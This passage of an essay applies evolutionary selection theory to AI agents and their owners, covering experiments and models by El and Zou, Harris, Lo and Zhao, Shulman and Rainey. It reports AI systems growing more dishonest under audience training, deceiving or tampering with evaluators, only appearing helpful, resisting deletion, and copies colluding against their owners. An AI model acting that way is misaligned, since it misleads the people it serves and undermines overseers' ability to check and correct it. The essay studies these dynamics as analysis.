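Selection may explain only about half of the 57-point rise in accuracy in the market that fined mistakes. Accuracy also rose by 29 points without selection, perhaps because Claude tends to make prompts more elaborate when it rewrites them, though with only ten runs this rise could be due to chance. In the market that charged for tokens, selection worked against the same tendency and left accuracy 57 points below the level without selection. Pilgrim and colleagues attribute the changes in accuracy in both markets and the fall in tokens to selection, but not the rise in tokens in the market that fined mistakes.

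In 8 of the 10 runs with a charge for tokens, all the final agents descended from a single original agent. This never happened without selection, though chance alone left only about 7 of the 20 original agents with descendants. Selection hadn't finished by the end of the runs, because the average agent, at 160 tokens an answer, was still losing 60 units a round and would have gone bankrupt in its seventeenth round.

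A toy market like this can show that selection can change the behaviour of a population of agents within 25 rounds, without any agent intending it, and can ruin a trait that the market doesn't reward. It doesn't measure how often this happens in real markets. The experiment used one model and one kind of task, and its agents never traded or communicated. The researchers also adjusted the population size, the number of rounds and the rewriting instruction in a pilot. Few real customers would keep paying for sums that are wrong nine times out of ten. The nearest real cases are jobs where customers can easily see the cost but not the quality, such as summarising documents that nobody else will read.

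The agents in this experiment were also domesticated by Boudry's definition, because people wrote the rules and controlled all copying. They still became useless to anyone who wanted correct answers. An owner who checked the answers would have stopped the experiment in the first few rounds, but an owner who checked only the bill would have been satisfied with the cost and let it continue.

### Models trained to win an audience

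Selection can also work on what a single model writes. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) had two fairly small models, Qwen and Llama, write sales pitches, election messages and social media posts. For each product, candidate or news story, a model wrote two versions. Twenty simulated people, played by another AI, chose between them, and the researchers fine-tuned the model on the version most of them preferred. A second method also trained the model to predict what the audience thought of each version. Training made the winning style part of the model's weights, so every later copy would inherit it.

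The trained models usually beat their untrained versions, but not by much. Qwen's posts won 57.5% of the time with the second method. Real people also chose the trained Llama model's sales pitches in 520 of 925 comparisons (56%).

Dishonesty mostly increased as well, although the researchers had told the models to stay truthful. One trained model advertised a watch case as silicone when the product description didn't mention the material. Another gave the death toll of a bombing as 80 when the article had said at least 78. The published percentage increases look large because the starting rates were low. Disinformation in Qwen's posts rose by 189%, from 1.7% of posts to 4.8%. Misrepresentation in Llama's sales pitches rose from 2.3% to 2.6%. All five harmful behaviours became more common in both models, except that disinformation in Llama's posts fell from 7.8% to between 5.5% and 6.6%.

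It's less clear that the models became dishonest because dishonesty helps them win. With the first method, Qwen's sales pitches did no better than before, at 50.1%, but misrepresentation still rose from 0.9% to 1.4%. El and Zou compared trained models with untrained ones, so some of the increase may come from the extra training rather than the audience's choices. Fine-tuning a model on versions picked at random would help separate these effects, as the condition without selection did for the arithmetic agents.

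Truthful sellers who train their AIs on customers' choices could end up with slightly less truthful AIs without anyone deciding to lie. To prevent this, they would have to check whether their AIs were becoming less truthful and perhaps give up some sales.

### AIs that design their successors

In both experiments, people decided how new variants would arise. Harris models a later stage, in which AIs design their own successors and humans control only how much computing power each one's successors receive. If $y_n(t)$ is the amount of program *n* in generation *t*, then

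$$y_m(t+1) = \sum_n Q_{mn}\, f_n\, y_n(t).$$

Here $f_n$ is the fitness of program *n*, which humans set by allocating computing power. $Q_{mn}$ is the probability that *n* designs program *m* as its successor, and it depends on the programs. Harris treats the possible programs as an endlessly branching tree, because a redesigned AI may have little in common with its parent and evolution practically never returns to an earlier program.

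Fitness need not rise in this model, because people reward programs for what they do now, not for what they will design. Suppose program X has a fitness of 2 but all its descendants have a fitness of 1, while program Y and all its descendants have a fitness of 1.5. X leads 2 to 1.5 after one generation, but Y leads 2.25 to 2 after two, and its lead keeps growing. A program's long-run success depends on the average growth factor of its whole line of descendants, which Harris calls the program's *lineage exponent*.

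Under a condition called *η-locking*, every program has at least some fixed probability η of producing a locked copy of itself, which has the same fitness and produces only identical copies. Harris proves that this condition rules out any lasting decline in fitness if programs' fitness has an upper limit. Average fitness then approaches the highest level that any program in the tree can reach or come close to.

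To see why, suppose η is 10% and the highest possible fitness is 2. In each generation, at least a tenth of the unlocked programs' successors are locked, so the number of unlocked programs can grow by a factor of at most 1.8. Once a program with a fitness of 1.9 appears, its locked copies multiply by 1.9 every generation and eventually outnumber all the unlocked programs. If an even fitter program appears, its locked copies eventually outnumber those.

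A weaker condition is that every program has at least a probability η of designing a successor no worse than itself. This sets a lower bound on long-run growth, but average fitness can keep fluctuating. If fitness has no upper limit, even locking can't stop large numbers of low-fitness programs from appearing repeatedly.

Developers could come close to locking by storing every version and continuing to run some of the old ones. Owners can't do the same, because no family can produce an exact copy of its founder in each generation. Their nearest equivalent is probably an obedient AI that keeps following an absent owner's instructions.

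High fitness in AIs is good for people only if people reward the right things. Harris supposes that an AI's fitness is the sum of two independent parts, one from real ability and one from deceiving its evaluators, and that deceptive AIs are as good as others at designing capable successors. With locking and an upper limit, the population approaches the maximum of both. For example, if ability can add up to 3 and deception up to 1, honest AIs of the highest ability have a fitness of 3. Equally able AIs with maximum deception have a fitness of 4, so their ratio to the honest ones grows by a third every generation.

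This result depends on deception being an advantage. If evaluators caught deceivers often enough to make deception a net disadvantage, selection would favour honesty. The model also leaves out communication between AIs, cooperation between lines and any change in how people respond, so its evaluators never tighten their checks after a scandal.

Harris suggests allocating computing power by objective tests instead of human judgement. AIs would then gain nothing from fooling evaluators, though they might still cheat on the tests. The market that charged for tokens was fully objective and its agents deceived nobody, but it still filled up with agents that gave wrong answers.

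Objective tests are also easier to find for some goals than for others. An owner who only wants a larger fortune can check the accounts to see which AIs earn the most, then copy those. A foundation that wants to use its money wisely has to judge whether an AI's advice was wise, and it may mistake persuasive advice for wise advice. If so, AIs may come to serve owners who want growth better than they serve others, even if every developer tries to make them equally loyal to all owners.

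## Can obedient AI agents replace their owners as the unit of selection?

AI agents vary and multiply much faster than owners do, so most of the selection in an economy full of AI could take place among agents. Whether this would make agents the *unit of selection*, in place of their owners, depends on what the phrase means. The philosopher Elisabeth Lloyd separated four questions that biologists had often confused, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains:

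- What competes as a whole? (This is the interactor.)
- What leaves copies? (This is the replicator.)
- Who or what benefits from the process in the long run?
- What acquires adaptations?

Something can fit one of these descriptions but not the others. In the 1960s, biologists rejected selection among groups of animals largely because they found no traits that had evolved for the group's benefit. The geneticist Sewall Wright later objected that groups can still differ in how well they last and spread. In 1987 John Maynard Smith, a critic of group selection, admitted he might be partly responsible for the confusion.

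"Adaptation" can mean a change in the mix of existing variants, as when dark moths became more common on sooty trees, or the evolution of new traits, as when Darwin's finches evolved beak shapes outside the range of their ancestors. Buying the better of two AI models resembles what happened to the moths, while redesigning a model over many generations could resemble what happened to the finches.

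The table applies the four questions to owners, firms, mandates and AI models.

| | Competes as a whole | Leaves copies | Benefits in the long run | Acquires adaptations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owner | Yes, through everything it holds | Loosely, through heirs and imitators | Yes, if its goal lasts | Slowly |
| Firm | Yes | Its routines do | Less than its shareholders do | Yes, in its routines |
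| Mandate | No, because someone has to carry it out | Yes, word for word | Yes, if more capital comes to serve it | Only if someone keeps revising it |
| AI model | Partly, because developers and users control its access to markets | Yes, exactly | Its line does, if later models descend from it | Yes, through training and redesign |

AI models have the strongest claim to be units of selection when the test is copying or adaptation, but the argument about owners' goals is mainly about who benefits. Over a century of breeding, wheat may change far more than the farmers who grow it, yet the farmers still sell the harvest. The biologist Richard Dawkins would count something as a beneficiary only if it starts the chain of causes, as he thinks genes do. With an obedient AI, the chain usually starts with somebody's instruction.

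### Firms, routines and model weights

In *The Firm as an Interactor*, Hodgson and Knudsen (2004) give four minimum conditions for an interactor. They think firms meet these conditions, with routines as the replicators inside them. First, if the interactor perishes, its component replicators almost certainly perish too. Second, its components deal with the outside world through it. Third, neither the interactor nor any single thing outside it depends on the other for survival. Fourth, the interactor's properties affect how many successors its components have.

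A bakery meets these conditions. If it goes bankrupt, its bakers keep their personal habits, but its way of getting 3,000 loaves into shops by six in the morning is lost. A team inside a firm usually doesn't meet them, because it rarely outlives the firm's bankruptcy, though a band of hunters would once have met them. Hodgson and Knudsen don't count a takeover as death, because the acquired firm lives on inside the buyer, but they add that its routines seldom survive intact.

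By the same test, an AI model that only its developer can run resembles the team. If the developer failed, the model might disappear too, unless someone bought its weights. A model that anyone can download would outlive any single company. But its copies work for different owners, and one copy can keep working after another's owner goes bankrupt. The copies share a fate only when something damages them all at once, such as a flaw in their common weights.

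AI could also make firms fail the test. Suppose a shipping company relies so heavily on a rented model that it would collapse if it lost access. The company then depends on something outside itself. The model can't count as one of the company's components, because it would survive the company's bankruptcy and keep working for others. The company would still compete under its own name, but it would no longer be an interactor in Hodgson and Knudsen's sense.

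Exact copying doesn't establish that AI models are the unit of selection. Gould and Lloyd (1999), in *Individuality and adaptation across levels of selection*, hold that interactors, not replicators, are the causal unit of selection. Godfrey-Smith doubts that evolution needs replicators. He prefers to speak of *reproducers*, which we can identify by knowing only "who came from whom, and roughly where one begins and another ends". Founders and their heirs easily meet that condition.

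Hodgson and Knudsen agree that some evolution happens without replicators. They keep the concept of a replicator because they want to explain how societies became so complex so quickly, and they argue that complexity can keep growing only if copying errors are small. Mandates and model weights are copied more accurately than families are. Hodgson and Knudsen also object to the idea that replicators copy themselves unaided. A bicycle, for example, can't produce another bicycle without people who know how to make and use them. Model weights on a disk likewise need a person or a running agent to copy them.

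### Two owners and two models

Suppose owners A and B each have 50 units of computing power and split it evenly between two lines of AI models, P and Q. Both lines obey whoever runs them. Under A, P grows by a factor of 1.0 and Q by 1.4. Under B, the factors are 1.1 and 1.5.

| | Model P | Model Q | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner A | 25 → 25 | 25 → 35 | 50 → 60 |
| Owner B | 25 → 27.5 | 25 → 37.5 | 50 → 65 |
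| Total | 50 → 52.5 | 50 → 72.5 | 100 → 125 |

Owner B's share of all computing power has risen to 52%, and model Q's to 58%. The mix of models has changed four times as much as the mix of owners because Q outgrows P by 0.4 under either owner, while B outgrows A by only 0.1 with either model. The multilevel form of Price's equation can track both changes. *From Firms to Computation* (Harré, 2025) gives the equation separate terms for the humans and the AI agents within each group.

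Selection among models is faster here, but it ends sooner. If nobody moves computing power from one model to the other, Q has 96% of the total after ten periods and B has 67%. After fifty periods, Q has practically everything, so it has almost nothing left to gain, and B has 97%.

The owners can also stop the change in models whenever they like. If both redivided their computing power evenly between P and Q at the start of every period, each model's share would keep returning to 50%, but B would still have 69% of the total computing power after ten periods.

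The spread of Q affects what the computing power is used for only if P and Q differ in something that instructions leave open. Suppose the model's own leanings determine a fraction *d* of what a unit of computing power does, and the owner's goal determines the rest. In the first period, the change of models shifts the overall result by 8*d* percentage points, and the change of owners shifts it by 2(1 − *d*). The two shifts are equal when *d* is 20%. This calculation is crude, but it shows that selection among obedient AIs could matter more than selection among owners even if owners decided most things.

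### What instructions leave open

An owner might tell an AI to run her hotels well and open new ones where it makes sense. A year of this work involves thousands of choices, too many for her to list in advance. Two obedient models could reasonably disagree about whether to close the hotel in a small town, how hard to bargain with a laundry, and how much to save for a bad year. A model's *defaults*, the ways it makes choices its owner left open, are probably the largest part of its discretion, and they will matter more as agents work for longer without new orders.

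A model's advice can change what the owner wants. For example, Q may suggest expanding where P would suggest raising wages. She may also ask her current model to choose or design the next one. If it judges candidates by its own idea of good management, it could pass that idea on unintentionally. The experiments on hidden traits suggest that it might also pass on leanings that nobody could find in the training text.

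The reply is that owners can notice and correct all this. Obedience helps a great deal, because an AI that tries to do what its owner wants will explain its choices when she asks and change them when she objects. Copying also helps, because she could put a hundred copies of P and Q through the same staged decisions and learn in an afternoon what might take ten years to learn about a human manager.

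Such tests will mostly reveal differences she has thought to look for. They can't reveal much about a leaning that every available model shares. If years of advice have shaped her wishes, she may also have lost the standard she would once have used to judge a model.

An owner who always buys the most profitable model is a hard case for both arguments. Suppose a woman owns a chain of nursing homes, tries two new models every year and keeps the one that earns more. Hodgson and Knudsen, following the psychologist Donald Campbell, call choices like hers *vicarious selection*, because her judgement of what works replaces selection by the market.

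Her instructions require the AI to look after residents properly but don't specify how long a carer should sit with someone who eats slowly. Models that allow less time save on wages. Suppose a model's profit has a correlation of -0.3 with the carer time it allows, and each year's models vary around the one she kept the year before. If she keeps the more profitable of two models each year, the time allowed falls by about 0.17 standard deviations a year. After ten years, the typical model allows less time than about 95% of those on offer at the start.

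If she only ever wanted money, she loses nothing, though the residents may suffer. If she wanted the residents to live well, the models have worked against her while obeying every instruction. She could easily discover this by weighing the residents, and fix it by adding a sentence to the mandate. But an owner who looks only at profit won't weigh them. And if slower meals cost enough, an owner who fixes the problem will lose ground to rivals who never check. In Lloyd's terms, the owner is still the interactor, the models leave the copies and acquire the adaptations, and her fortune grows while her wish for good care loses out.

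So agents can have a lot of discretion even when owners could easily correct it. How much it matters depends on what owners measure and whether they will accept lower profits to change it. Selection among owners can therefore act on their willingness to check their agents.

### Helpful AIs and the people who repair them

*The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, November 2026) asks whether selection would favour helpful AIs if nothing guaranteed their obedience. In the model, an AI either puts all its resources into multiplying or uses some of them to provide a service to humans. Lo and Zhao call the helpful AI "aligned", but this describes only its behaviour. They don't assume that it tries to do what any principal wants.

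In normal times, selection tends to work against helpful AIs because helping people slows their growth. The benefits to humanity don't offset this disadvantage, because they reach every AI lineage, including those that contribute nothing. But copies of one model can all fail together, for example because of a flaw in their weights. If people then restore mainly the copies that have been helpful, helpfulness improves an AI's chance of surviving such a failure.

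Let *f* be the share of a lineage's copies that help, *p* the chance of a shared failure in each cycle of training and deployment, and *c* the fraction of its resources that a copy gives up by helping. If people restore only helpful copies and the AIs can't restore themselves, the lineage's average log growth is, apart from a constant,

$$p\log f + (1-p)\log(1-fc).$$

This is highest when *f* = *p*/*c*, or when *f* = 1 (every copy helps) if *p* is larger than *c*. If the chance of failure is 2% and helping reduces a copy's growth factor by 10%, the best share of helpful copies is 20%. A lineage with no helpful copies would die out at the first shared failure, while one with only helpful copies would lose 10% of its growth factor in every normal cycle.

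The insurance loses value if people make mistakes or AIs can repair themselves. If people restore helpful copies with probability *s* and the others with probability 1 − *s*, and *h* is the AIs' capacity for restoring themselves divided by the capacity people provide, the best share is

$$f^* = \frac{p}{c} - (1-p)\,\frac{(1-s)+h}{2s-1},$$

or zero if this is negative. In the example, an *s* of 95% lowers the best share from 20% to about 15%. If *h* is also 10%, it falls to about 4%. Helpfulness disappears altogether if *s* is below about 86%, or if *h* reaches about 20%, however well people choose.

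Selection can bring about these failures by itself. A lineage may invest in its own backups and abruptly stop helping people once backups give it more protection than helping does for the same resources. Even without better technology, growing numbers of AIs can dilute a fixed amount of human support until it is no longer worth earning. People may also stop checking which AIs are helpful. Checking takes effort, and if everyone shares the benefits, those who leave it to others do better. If the people who check keep enough of the benefit, checking can survive, but only if enough people are already doing it.

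Punishment doesn't reliably solve the problem. In one of Lo and Zhao's examples, helping reduces an AI's growth by 10%, merely appearing helpful reduces it by 15%, and evaluators misjudge one AI in ten. Genuinely helpful AIs win only if the penalty for seeming unhelpful removes between about 12% and 56% of an AI's growth. A weaker penalty leaves selfish AIs ahead, and a stronger one favours AIs that only appear helpful, because evaluators never penalise them by mistake. Lo and Zhao also cite a real evaluation at OpenAI in 2026, in which roughly 1,200 agents directed much of their activity towards understanding, fooling or tampering with the system that graded them.

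The bleakest results depend on the assumption that an AI loses more by helping than it gains. If people also reward helpful AIs in normal times, and the extra reward makes up for what the AIs lose by helping, selection favours complete helpfulness even when failures are rare. Much of today's market works roughly like this, since companies give more computing power to models that customers pay for. The parameters are hard to estimate, and Lo and Zhao present their thresholds as theoretical conditions, not forecasts.

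The model leaves out the organisations that own AI, so it is difficult to apply to obedient agents. In the model, an AI that reinvests everything on its owner's orders would look exactly like one that cares only about multiplying. In the example of four owners, the growth-minded owner's AI would count as self-directed and the charitable foundation's as helpful, though both obey their owners. Where AIs depend on people for repairs, the foundation would then benefit from its generosity only if those people cared which owner had been generous.

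### Copies that act as one

The insurance also depends on copies within a lineage acting independently. Lo and Zhao show that if all the copies did the same thing in each cycle, selection would favour either complete helpfulness or none. Copies of one mind might well act together, and they could gain a lot by doing so.

Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, considers software that imitates particular human brains closely enough to do their work. He expects competition to favour *superorganisms*, groups of related copies whose members will sacrifice themselves for shared aims. Such a group could save a worker's mind at its most alert, start a fresh copy for every short task, and delete the copy afterwards. It could also teach the same mind in thousands of different ways and keep the copy that learned best. Regular resets would stop the copies' values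 from drifting apart. Copies that cared about their own survival would resist being deleted or reset. If competition had pushed wages down to the cost of running a copy, even a modest gain in productivity could let superorganisms price their competitors out of the market.

Robin Hanson replied in *Shulman On Superorgs* that property rights, contracts and trade would provide most of these gains more cheaply. A mind could agree before being copied that its copies would end when they could no longer pay for themselves. Hanson adds that members of winning systems tend to share values closely within a small group, such as a team or a firm, and much less across a nation. Large minds in different jobs adapt to local conditions, and detecting changes in their values may be expensive. A single generalist version may also lose to specialists. Hanson therefore expects somewhat larger groups, but not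 one that covers a whole civilisation.

Obedient AIs would make Shulman's groups easier to form, since they would accept deletion if their owner wanted it. The group's shared aim would be the owner's. A company staffed by a thousand copies of one such model would hold together better than most human firms. Because the copies would hardly differ, selection would have little effect within the company and would act mainly between companies, and so between their owners.

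If copies of Q were loyal to each other across company boundaries, they might favour Q whenever their owners asked which model to buy, and the lineage could become an interactor with aims of its own. But that would be a failure of intent alignment, because each copy would put the other copies ahead of its owner.

### An owner and an AI as one individual

The unit of selection could also be a human and an AI together. Rainey and Hochberg (2025), in *Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?*, ask whether the two could become so dependent on each other that selection acts on the combination. According to the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *Between Cooperation and Convergence*, they compare this to the ancient merger of two microbes that gave rise to complex cells.

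Rainey (2023), in *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI*, argues that humans and AI that work closely together would become a single unit of selection only if children inherited the interactions between human and AI that affect their parents' fitness. Copying the algorithms on the parents' devices to the children's could be a simple way to arrange this. In *Autogenic transitions in individuality* (2026), Rainey says that current AI systems broadly fit a different pattern. They persist, and their developers keep retraining them, so they change the conditions under which people live and reproduce. But no combination of human and AI has offspring of its own.

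A rich family could come closer. Suppose an AI has helped a woman run her hotels for thirty years, and she leaves each of her two children half the hotels and a full copy of the AI, including its records of what she wanted and why. Each pair of heir and AI would resemble the original pair, and the pairs could grow at different rates. The children would probably keep more of her goals than they would have without the AI, so the transmission term in Price's equation would shrink.

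Even if such pairs counted as evolutionary individuals, they might not think as a single agent. Shi (2026), in *From evolutionary individuality to cognitive integration*, asks what further organisation a pair would need to do so. An obedient AI would still take its orders from the heir, who could overrule or replace it.

Rainey notes that in earlier mergers of this kind, the parts gave up much of their autonomy. An heir who could no longer run a hotel without the AI would also have given up some autonomy, even if the AI obeyed every order.
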